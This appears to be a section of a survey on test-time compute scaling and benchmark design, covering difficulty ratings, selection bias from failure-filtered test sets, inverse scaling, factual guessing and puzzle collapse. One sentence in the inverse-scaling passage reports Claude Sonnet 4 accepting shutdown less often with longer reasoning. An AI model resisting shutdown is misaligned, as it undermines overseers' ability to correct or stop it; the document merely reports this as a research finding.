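The index has two further limits for studying test-time scaling. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that it uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, which hides how much the extra effort raised the score. The index also rates whole benchmarks, so it cannot identify the individual problems needed to fill a gap in a scaling curve.

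### KCSAT-ML: problems rated by half a million students

Few mathematics tests come with good data on how many people fail each problem. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 664 problems from the South Korean college entrance exams of 2014 to 2025. For 339 of them, official error rates are available from national cohorts of roughly half a million students a year. The paper classifies a problem as easy if up to 50% of students missed it and hard if at least 76% did, which splits the 339 into 148 easy, 113 medium and 78 hard problems.

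The error rates predicted models' results better than the points examiners had assigned to each problem. When models used little or no reasoning, error rates explained 27% of the variation in average model accuracy, compared with 15% for points. With reasoning turned on, the figures were 18% and 5%.

Students' error rates are only a rough measure of difficulty. Park and colleagues removed the answer options from multiple-choice problems before giving them to models, so only students could guess from the options. Students had 100 minutes for the whole exam, so some errors on late problems probably came from running out of time. Before 2022, different groups of students took different versions of the exam, so equal error rates may not mean equal difficulty.

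With reasoning on, token use rose roughly in line with the human error rate, by about 102 tokens per percentage point. A problem that 90% of students missed would take about 8,000 more tokens than one that 10% missed. The correlation was 0.59, so human error accounts for about a third of the variation in token use.

Accuracy gains from reasoning were largest on problems of moderate difficulty and smaller on the hardest. On the 23 problems that at least 93% of students missed, Qwen3-VL-32B solved none without reasoning, and its reasoning version solved 6. Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy on easier problems. On 11 of 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students missed, the same model family went from mostly right to mostly wrong when it used reasoning.

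Park and colleagues propose a measure called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG) to show where reasoning helps. Let *H* be the share of hard problems on which the model fails more often than students do, and *E* the same share for easy problems. Then

$$\text{DRG}=(H_{\text{off}}-H_{\text{on}})-(E_{\text{off}}-E_{\text{on}}),$$

where "off" and "on" refer to the model without reasoning and at its lowest reasoning setting. If *H* falls from 80% to 20% and *E* from 90% to 50%, DRG is 60 − 40, or +20 points. A positive value means that reasoning closed the gap with students mainly on hard problems, and a negative value means mainly on easy ones.

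Models with similar scores can have quite different DRG values. Among five model families that scored between 86% and 99%, DRG ranged from −4.0 for GPT-5 to +18.0 for GPT-5.1. In families with several reasoning settings, DRG at the lowest setting correlated strongly with DRG at the highest (0.94), so more reasoning hardly changed the pattern.

Park and colleagues treat DRG as a measure of reasoning quality, but it depends heavily on how well the model performs without reasoning. A model that fails every problem without reasoning and solves every problem with it gets a DRG of zero, the same as a model that does not improve. A model that already beats students on most easy problems has little left to gain there, so any large improvement makes its DRG positive. DRG is useful for showing where a model improves, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons poorly.

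Problems that are hard for people can also be too easy to measure further gains in models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% with reasoning, or about 337 of the 339 problems. At least three-quarters of the students who took the exam got the hard problems wrong, but results on those problems can no longer show whether a larger budget helps a model this strong.

### What happens when test builders keep the problems a model failed

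Test builders often find hard problems by running a model and keeping what it gets wrong. This also selects problems on which the model was unlucky. Suppose a pool has 500 problems that a model solves with probability 0.5 and 500 that it solves with probability 0.02. After one attempt at each, the expected number of failures is

$$500\times0.5+500\times0.98=740.$$

The model scored zero on those 740 problems by construction. If it tries them again, its expected score is

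$$\frac{250\times0.5+490\times0.02}{740}\approx18\%.$$

The model and the budget are the same in both runs, so an evaluator who compared the runs would report an 18-point gain that did not happen. Requiring more failures before keeping a problem reduces the effect.

| Failures required | Problems kept | Share that the model solves half the time | Score on a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 34% | 18% |
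| 2 | 605 | 21% | 12% |
| 4 | 492 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 409 | 0.1% | 2% |

Too much filtering removes useful problems. Requiring 100 failures would leave only about 66 problems, and the discarded ones would include most of those that a budget of 100 attempts could solve. Filtering also never removes faulty problems, so their share of the set grows. If the pool also had 20 problems with broken answer keys, they would make up under 3% of the set after one round and about 23% after 100.

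Filtering also changes the shape of the scaling curve. With a perfect checker, coverage of the original 1,000 problems is 26% at 1 attempt, 59% at 10 and 93% at 100, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. On the 740 problems kept because the first attempt failed, coverage with fresh attempts is 18%, 46% and 91%, so returns seem to accelerate. Evaluators can avoid the false 18-point gain by discarding the attempts they used for filtering, but the new curve still describes only the problems they kept.

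Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test of this kind, since Phan and colleagues accepted only questions that leading models had failed. A University of Sydney (2026) article reports early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. Differences of a few points between such low scores are weak evidence of ability, because the questions were filtered using models of the same generation, which could gain a little just by trying again. MATH-Beyond used a much stricter filter, since at least one small model had failed each of its 181 problems in all 1,024 attempts. *SABRE* (2026), which generates image questions, keeps those that a chosen model answers wrongly and then requires people to check them, because a wrong answer may come from a bad question.

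METR selects tasks less strictly. It mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might be able to do in a year or two, and it acknowledges in its note on limitations that there may be a selection bias.

A set filtered against one model may be much easier for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. After filtering, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used as the filter, scored 20.4% with the question hidden, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Comparisons on such a set are unfair to the model used as the filter.

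Some researchers instead remove the hardest questions. To compare ways of choosing among answers, *FUSE* (2026) used 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and excluded any that had received no correct response. A single answer was then right 52.1% of the time. The exclusion makes sense for this comparison because no selection method can pick a correct answer from a set that has none, but it removes much of the room for improvement needed to study larger budgets.

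### Does extra compute help more on hard problems?

Published findings seem to disagree about how problem difficulty affects the gains from test-time compute. Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft concluded in 2025 that these gains shrink as problems become more complex. On small route-planning problems, repeated calls raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42% to 95% when a perfect checker picked the answer, but on large ones, up to 256 calls brought no significant improvement.

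In the AI Security Institute's study, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' gains in reach were often concentrated on harder tasks. The pattern appeared on four of six benchmarks and was statistically significant on three: the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench.

Balachandran and colleagues gave the same model more compute, whereas McFadyen and colleagues compared older and newer models at large budgets, so both patterns can appear in the same data. The table gives hypothetical success rates for an old and a new model, and the gains that follow from the coverage formula.

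| | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's success rate | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| New model's success rate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Old model's gain from 1 to 100 attempts | 50 points | 85 points | 2 points |
| New model's gain from 1 to 100 attempts | 10 points | 70 points | 62 points |
| New model's lead at 1 attempt | 40 points | 28 points | 1 point |
| New model's lead at 100 attempts | 0 points | 13 points | 61 points |

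Extra compute barely helps the old model on the hard problem. At 100 attempts, most of the new model's lead comes from that problem, but at a single attempt its lead is largest on the easy one. Whether newer models improve most on hard tasks therefore depends on the compute budget.

"Hard" is therefore useful only in relation to a model and a budget. The route-planning results in *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, support this. On the hardest problems, which had 13 points, the reasoning model o1 kept improving, and much faster than GPT-4o. The peak at moderate difficulty in KCSAT-ML also fits, because extra compute adds little when problems are too easy or too hard for a model.

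Snell and colleagues found that no method they tried made much progress on the hardest fifth of their 500 MATH problems with up to 256 generations. Frontier models have since solved nearly all 500, so the hardest fifth was beyond the reach of one 2024 model, not of test-time compute in general.

Part of the Institute's result may come from how it measured difficulty. McFadyen and colleagues rated each task by its median solve rate across the models tested. If nearly every model solves a task, newer models have no room to improve on it, so their gains have to appear on harder tasks. But the gains did not appear on harder tasks in Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. Faulty answer keys could be the reason on Humanity's Last Exam.

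It is less clear whether the best method depends on difficulty, though Snell and colleagues found that it did. On easy problems, a single chain of revisions worked best, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Search guided by a second model that scored each step helped on moderately hard problems, but on easy ones it did worse as the compute budget grew, probably because it exploited errors in the scores. Choosing the method by difficulty used up to four times less compute to match the usual approach of picking the best of many complete answers. They acknowledge that this figure excludes the compute for the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

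*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, recommending the same method for easy and hard problems. The study tested eight open-weight models on AIME and GPQA Diamond and split the problems into an easy and a hard half. For some models, difficulty did affect whether short or long answers were more reliable. Qwen3-32B's short answers were right more often on easy problems (75% against 63% for long ones), and its long answers were right more often on hard problems (45% against 22%). For both halves, the paper recommends taking a vote over many answers when compute is plentiful, and choosing a method based on the type of model when it is limited.

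Relative difficulty explains some of this disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues averaged difficulty over all eight models, so the hard half of their problems was very hard for DAPO-32B, which got 5% right, but only moderately hard for DeepSeek-R1, which got 48% to 61%. For R1, voting probably still picks the right answer on many of these problems. It often fails for weaker models, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems.

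Differences in method may explain the rest of the disagreement. Snell and colleagues trained models to revise answers and to score partial solutions, while Agarwal and colleagues used neither technique. Testing both sets of methods on the same current models, with difficulty measured separately for each model, would show whether the best method still changes with difficulty.

Relative difficulty also fails to explain why models' token use varies so much between tasks. In a calendar-planning test, Balachandran and colleagues found that token use kept rising as the constraints tightened, and accuracy held up fairly well. On route planning, token use levelled off once problems had about 11 points, while accuracy kept falling. The coverage formula assumes that the evaluator sets the compute for each problem, but compute also depends partly on when a reasoning model stops generating, and it may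 have stopped too early on the larger route problems.

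## Whether hard problems are needed to expose reasoning failures

The scarcity argument assumes that reasoning models fail only on problems near or beyond the limit of their abilities. If "hard" means hard for the model, this is true almost by definition, because a problem the model keeps getting wrong is hard for it. The claim is more substantive if "hard" means long, or difficult for people, since those problems take a lot of work to write and check. Evaluators can test that version by looking for failures on short problems that people find easy.

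### Traps that work better when models reason for longer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons longer, an effect they call inverse scaling. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

The simplest task is counting. A question might give the model an apple and an orange, add one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. A second version uses snippets of Python code as the distraction. Each version has 2,500 questions.

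The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In one setup, they set a reasoning budget, which for most models ranged from no reasoning to thousands of tokens. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, took five answers to each question, and compared the shortest answers with the longest.

Without reasoning, Opus 4 got nearly every count right. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the probability version and to about 80% on the code version. R1's accuracy fell much further on questions with five probability statements, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved on the code version as its budget increased.

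R1's 40-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appeared only when the model chose its own length. A model that has made an error may write more while trying to resolve a contradiction, so a long answer can be a result of the error rather than its cause. On a set of 200 logic puzzles, longer answers were also less accurate when models chose the length, but the results were mixed when the researchers set it. Opus 4's losses on the counting task are more convincing because they appeared in both setups.

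Familiar wording can also cause reasoning errors. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often treated this as the birthday paradox and applied the elaborate solution that problem normally needs. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on these questions, probably because the statements hid the resemblance to familiar problems.

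In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which made its predictions worse. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Longer reasoning also changed some answers to questions that have no correct answer. When asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of responses with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, although most other models showed no such shift.

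Gema and colleagues found no such losses on four standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, where accuracy stayed high as reasoning increased. One of the four, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to school problems, so irrelevant text alone does not seem to cause the losses. The distraction may have to suggest a calculation. Ordinary easy problems therefore did not expose the failure, and ordinary hard ones probably would not have either, because they seldom contain a puzzle unrelated to the question.

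All nine models are now well behind the best current models, and newer ones seem to fall for fewer tricks. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions, Claude Fable scored 81.9%, close to the 83.7% average of nine people. The benchmark's makers have since struck out their statement that people outperform every model tested. But a high score at one reasoning setting does not show whether the same model would do worse with more reasoning, so whether current models show inverse scaling remains an open question.

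### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Some questions give a model little to reason about. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without giving them access to search. For most models, accuracy did not consistently improve with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

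However, wrong answers often increased. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the share rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one example, the model's reasoning began with a guess that a scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and ended by expressing fairly strong confidence in the wrong year. A scaling curve that plots only accuracy would have been flat and hidden this change.

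Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with information theory. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, cannot be worked out from anything else. If *A* is the correct answer, *W* the trained model and *Y* its response, then

$$I(A;Y)\le I(A;W),$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning only processes what the model already contains, so the response cannot reveal more about the fact than the model does.

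The inequality sets a limit but does not show that a model has reached it. A model may need some reasoning to retrieve a fact it has stored. Gemini 2.5 gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because it often could not finish its reasoning in 256 tokens. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens did not improve the score further.

In these results, the scaling curve was flat for a third reason: the models lacked the facts they needed to answer. The tests still had plenty of valid unsolved questions, and the budgets were large enough for the models to finish. Harder problems or more tokens would not have supplied the missing facts, but a search tool probably would have.

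### Easy questions asked many times

Models can also fail easy questions intermittently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three variations. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

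The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% under the 16-answer rule. Faisal reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the 16-answer rule. Claude Fable 5.2 got credit for 73.7% of families and the weakest model for 18.6%.

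The 16-answer rule requires all 16 answers to be correct, while coverage requires only one. A model with success rate *p* succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts with probability *p*^*k*.

| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in 16 | Success in all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 100% | 19% |
| 99% | 100% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 98% |

Coverage cannot distinguish these four success rates after 16 attempts, but the stricter score separates them clearly. Evaluators can therefore recover some headroom on a nearly saturated test by requiring repeated success, without writing harder questions. They need enough attempts, though, because a failure that happens once in 1,000 tries barely lowers the score until there are several hundred attempts.

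If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would have swept about 70% of the families. It actually swept 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in roughly ten of the 136 families. Much of its unreliability comes from particular questions it tends to get wrong, and less comes from random slips. The variations matter for the same reason, since a single question from a family might happen to be one the model can answer.

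Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models. According to Faisal, this included mistakes about positions, directions or paths (31% of all errors) and counts of objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. Reasoning about a picture does little good if the model has misread it, and the result on factual questions was similar.

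The exam's support for the idea that models fail where people succeed is less clear. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, but the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. People would also lose points under the 16-answer rule. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy ones, because each original had to cause at least one error among five models that attempted it four times each, and reviewers kept only those where a failure would look absurd. The exam shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are in everyday use.

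The gap between people and models is much larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. Of the 85 questions, GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, both at their highest effort settings. Newer models may do better, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November with 2,876 visual questions, still reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

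Similar inconsistency appears in text, which matters because someone defending the scarcity argument could reasonably say that misreading a picture is not a failure of reasoning. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from existing tests, including GSM8K, and measured how reliably models answered every version. It compared 164 pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than 3 points. In 40 pairs, the more accurate model was reliable on fewer questions, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of them. Choosing between two similar models by their ordinary scores can therefore mean choosing the less reliable one.

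### The case for long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple, is the best-known argument for testing models on problems of increasing length. It uses four adjustable puzzles, and a program checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 moves |
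| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of *N* checkers by sliding and jumping forwards | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

One study compared models that reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. On MATH-500, the two types had similar coverage when given the same total compute. They differed on puzzles, which were sampled 25 times at each size. Ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both fell to zero accuracy on large ones. An evaluator using only MATH-500 would have missed both the advantage of reasoning on medium puzzles and its failure on large ones.

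Token use rose with puzzle size at first, then fell as accuracy approached zero, even though most attempts were well below the 64,000-token limit. Raising the limit would probably have done little for models that were already stopping early. Providing the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help much either, although the model then only had to carry out the steps.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the collapse came largely from the test. It raised three objections, some stronger than others.

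The first objection concerns output length. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the output limit, so a model could not have written it out. The Apple researchers removed sizes above 12 disks in a revised version. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens, far below the limit. Their first wrong move at that size typically came after about 40 moves.

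The objection about impossible puzzles was correct. Six or more pairs cannot all cross the river in a boat that holds three, so zero was the only possible score on those versions. The revised paper uses fewer than six pairs. Its main finding for this puzzle still holds because most models failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair version has a solution.

The *Comment* also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and the original results support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. They now mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

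A sharp drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model's reasoning has failed, because a small, steady error rate can also cause one. A solver that randomly makes one mistake in every 200 moves, on average, would complete 86% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and under 1% of ten-disk puzzles, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) argues that genuine step-by-step reasoning should deteriorate gradually and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But the paper also gives the probability of completing *L* moves as *p*^*L*, where *p* is the chance of getting each move right. This formula predicts a sharp drop even if the model follows the right method throughout.

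Some of the Apple results do not fit a steady error rate, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks. With a steady rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. Random sampling was not the main cause of the failures either, since DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with sampling on and none with it off. Puzzle size evidently affected how well the models carried out individual steps.

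Later models still fail on larger versions of these puzzles. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported results for six models on nine adjustable puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in the Apple study. Accuracy was high on small versions and dropped sharply beyond a size that depended on the puzzle, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. None of the six is among the best models of late 2026, so today's models may fail at quite different sizes.

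A model that can run code avoids the problem, since a short program solves Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. The Apple researchers excluded tools because they wanted to study the reasoning itself. That makes sense for their question, but it limits what we can infer from the collapse about practical work. Recent agents can finish week-long software tasks using files, notes and programs to do some of the tracking.

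Evaluators can also test whether a model loses track separately from whether it can find a method. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the model only has to execute it. One version shows the model the whole history, and another shows only the current position and asks for the next move. If a model does better in the second version, the accumulated text contributed to its errors. If it also fails on single moves, evaluators did not need a long puzzle to find the fault.

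### Which problems find which failures

| Failure | What exposes it | Would more hard problems have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track over many steps | Long problems with steps that a program can check | Yes, if they are long enough |
| Running out of ideas | Open-ended problems with better solutions still to find | Yes |
| Following a distraction or a familiar pattern | Traps in easy questions | Only by accident |
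| Guessing at unknown facts | Factual questions scored separately for errors and refusals | Only if they test recall and record refusals |
| Misreading a picture | A wide variety of images | Only if they depend on careful looking |
| Answering inconsistently | Repeated attempts and reworded questions | Not without repetition |

Hard problems are often a poor way to diagnose the last four failures. If a model solves a research-level problem 30% of the time, a wrong answer could come from a missing idea, a misread diagram or an arithmetic error. If the same model miscounts coffee mugs, the mistake has far fewer possible causes.

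The premise that failures appear only on hard problems is therefore false if "hard" means long or difficult for people. But the scarcity argument does not depend on this premise, because it is mainly about how far the gains from extra compute extend, which easy questions cannot measure.

Even then, not every kind of hard problem is scarce. A program can easily add disks to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which gives evaluators more tests of whether a model loses track. Tests of whether a model runs out of ideas are harder to produce. Adding steps to a puzzle with a known method would not have exposed the plateau that Liu and colleagues found in coding agents. A shortage of hard problems therefore matters more for this failure than for the other five in the table.

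## How hard problems are supplied, and tests without a top score

To test whether a model stops finding new ideas, evaluators need problems that can't be made by adding steps to an old puzzle. These problems can come from expert authors, competitions, computer programs, other models or open research questions. Evaluators can also change the scoring so that a problem still distinguishes between models after all of them have solved it.

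### What a hard problem costs

Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark as something that wears out. In their model, an item is most informative about the leading models when its difficulty θ matches their capability *c*. Producing an item of difficulty θ costs *C*(θ), with

$$C'(\theta)>0,\qquad C''(\theta)>0.$$

The cost of an item rises with its difficulty, at an increasing rate. New items must be near the frontier to be useful, so each costs about *C*(*c*), and this cost accelerates as models improve. Esposito and Zhang also expect benchmark makers to invest too little, because a maker pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit to researchers, regulators and buyers.

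The idea that cost accelerates with difficulty is an assumption, and it greatly affects the estimated cost of hard items. If the easiest item costs $100 and each step in difficulty adds $100, an item ten steps harder costs $1,100. If each step doubles the cost instead, the same item costs $102,400. Difficulty also has no natural unit, so the same costs could accelerate on one scale and rise linearly on another.

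The supporting data come from micro1, a company that sells expert work and therefore gains if hard evaluation work looks valuable. People doing the hardest quarter of its tasks earned a premium over their usual pay that was about 28 percentage points higher than for people doing the easiest quarter, after Esposito and Zhang controlled for field, credentials and experience. For someone with a given usual wage, an hour of the hardest work therefore costs at most about 28% more than an hour of the easiest. That is too little to make costs soar, so the rest of any steep rise would have to come from longer writing times, more rejected drafts or the need for people who are harder to find.

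Rejected drafts can raise costs steeply even if pay stays the same. Humanity's Last Exam needed about five candidate questions for each one that the leading models failed, and 28 for each question in the public exam. If writing a candidate costs *w* and models fail a share *f* of candidates, each problem they fail costs *w*/*f*. If models failed only 1% of such candidates, finding one would take 100 candidates instead of five. Question writers would presumably learn to write harder candidates, but rejected drafts are still a more convincing reason for rising costs than the pay data.

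A benchmark task can take more work to grade than to write. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) cite OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, whose developers spent twice as much effort per task on the grading program as on the task itself. For METR's long software tasks, the largest known expense is timing people as they attempt them, which can cost thousands of dollars per attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for a set called Open Problems gives no amount but names mathematicians' pay as the main cost, because both the problems and the programs that check them take a lot of labour.

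### Experts and competitions

Experts usually write problems they can solve themselves so that they can supply the answers, which limits how hard the problems can be. Epoch AI's announcement of the *FrontierMath* Open Problems set explains that, by the end of 2025, AI systems were already solving problems designed so that only the top human experts could solve them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room for higher scores at that level. Answer keys written by experts can also contain errors, as FrontierMath's did.

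Esposito and Zhang describe hard items as those that require deep knowledge, depend on judgment that nobody can reduce to rules, resist pattern-matching, and often have answers that experts dispute. Disputed answers are a serious problem for a scaling curve, which needs the same grading at every budget. If experts disagree about 10% of the answers, the top of the curve is hard to interpret.

Research produces a few new expert-level problems as a by-product. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project that uses problems mathematicians have solved in their own work but never published. Every problem is therefore solvable, and no model can have seen the solution. For seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade.

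Thirty experts graded the 39 proofs by hand, with two or three experts per proof. A scaling curve would need far more grading. For a single model, ten problems at five budgets, with five runs each, would produce 250 proofs and require 500 to 750 reviews.

New competition exams cost evaluators almost nothing, and models cannot have seen the problems in training if the exam is recent enough. Some come with results from thousands of human entrants, as in KCSAT-ML. Competitions that require written proofs have their own judges. According to Epoch AI, the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

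But exams are short, and their writers set the difficulty for human test-takers. AIME supplies 30 problems a year, so collecting the 600 needed to detect a three-point gain in the earlier paired example would take 20 years, and the oldest problems would be online that whole time. Even a new exam would be of little use for studying large compute budgets if the best models solved nearly all of it with small ones.

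### Programs that generate problems

A generator can produce any number of problems at a chosen difficulty. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one for school-style arithmetic because GSM8K has few long problems. Only 26 of its roughly 1,300 test problems take exactly eight operations.

The generator works in four steps:

1. It draws a random network of quantities, connected by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.
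2. It picks one quantity as the question and counts the operations on the shortest path to the answer. That count is the difficulty.
3. It turns the network into a story about a zoo, a school district or a film festival. Some operations are left for the reader to infer, such as adding lions and monkeys to get the total number of animals.
4. If the evaluator wants a longer text, it adds quantities that depend on the relevant ones but never affect the answer.

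The program has every value, so it also supplies the answer key. The key is very reliable but not perfect, because some of the harder problems can have more than one solution. Zhou and colleagues made such cases less likely but could not rule them out.

The 18 models tested were from early 2025 or before. Their accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve as the number of operations in a problem rose. On the hardest type of problem, GPT-4o dropped below 50% at 18 operations, o1-mini at 50, o3-mini at 70 and DeepSeek R1 at 100. A test that stopped at 12 operations, as GSM8K does, would have missed most of the difference between these models.

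Zhou and colleagues scored each model by the area under this curve, continuing until accuracy fell below 5%. The score has no fixed maximum, because a better model gets longer problems. For two small models, the area increased almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

The coverage formula explains why. Suppose accuracy on a problem with *n* operations is

$$p(n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(n-m)/s}},$$

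where *m* is the length at which the model is right half the time and *s* sets how gradually accuracy falls. Well beyond *m*, this is close to *e*^(−(*n*−*m*)/*s*). With *k* attempts, the model can usually solve problems down to a success rate of about 1/*k*, which means lengths up to

$$n\approx m+s\ln k.$$

Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore lets the model solve problems with about 2.3*s* more operations. The line does not level off at high compute, because the generator can always produce problems hard enough to need more.

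The straight line is evidence only about long arithmetic stories, though. A model that can run code would probably translate the story into a short program and calculate the answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy on one easy type of problem dropped suddenly because models hit a limit on output length, so the researchers had to change the question to measure reasoning instead.

Making a problem longer does not always make it harder. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) wanted a harder version of a task that asks whether expressions such as "not True or False" are true. They added many more clauses, but their test model stayed accurate by treating the expression as a line of Python code. They then replaced some parts with statements in words or mathematics that the model had to judge separately.

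Kazemi and colleagues did this for all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, an older benchmark on which the best models scored above 90%. They made each task harder until two Google models both scored below 70%. The new test has 4,520 questions, and the best model then available scored 44.8%. That figure is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores. For example, scores of 90% and 10% on two tasks have a harmonic mean of 18%.

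This method is less vulnerable to luck than keeping individual questions that a model failed. If a model's true accuracy on a 200-question task is 70%, its score will usually be within about 6 points of that, so chance cannot explain much of the apparent difficulty. But although questions were easy to produce, making them hard required people to come up with a new design for each task, sometimes after studying how the model was solving it.

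### Problems written by models

A model could write test problems much faster than people can, but somebody has to know the right answers. If the model provides the answer by solving its own problem, the problem is one it can already solve. Such a problem may still be useful for testing a weaker model, or the same model at a smaller budget than it used to write the problem, but it cannot extend the scaling curve past what the model that wrote it could do.

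Some problems are easier to make than to solve. A model can multiply two large primes and set the product as a factoring problem, or choose a solution and build a puzzle around it. Either way, the answer is correct by construction. But these problems tend to resemble one another, and a standard program can often solve those that aren't practically impossible.

Models can also convert existing questions into a form that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom mention OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about number sequences that software translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The set is large, but it is uncertain how mathematically interesting the conjectures are. For the pair's own benchmark, Bloom reviewed each machine-written translation, because a small mistake can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one.

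Dong and colleagues would let language models draft the code that grades a task, with people auditing it, but would not let a model judge answers during the test. They present this as a design choice rather than a finding. It makes sense for measuring a scaling curve, because a larger budget gives the tested model more chances to produce a wrong answer that a judge model would accept.

### Unsolved problems with answers a computer can check

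If a computer can recognise a correct solution to a problem, nobody needs to know the solution in advance. In Esposito and Zhang's model, harder items cost more because they need more capable authors, but that link doesn't hold for these problems. Mathematics has many questions that no expert has been able to solve but that take only a few lines to state.

Epoch AI's Open Problems set uses questions whose answer is a specific object. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, where any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Finding one is extremely hard, but a program can check a candidate in moments. In August 2026, a team of three people and Claude found one.

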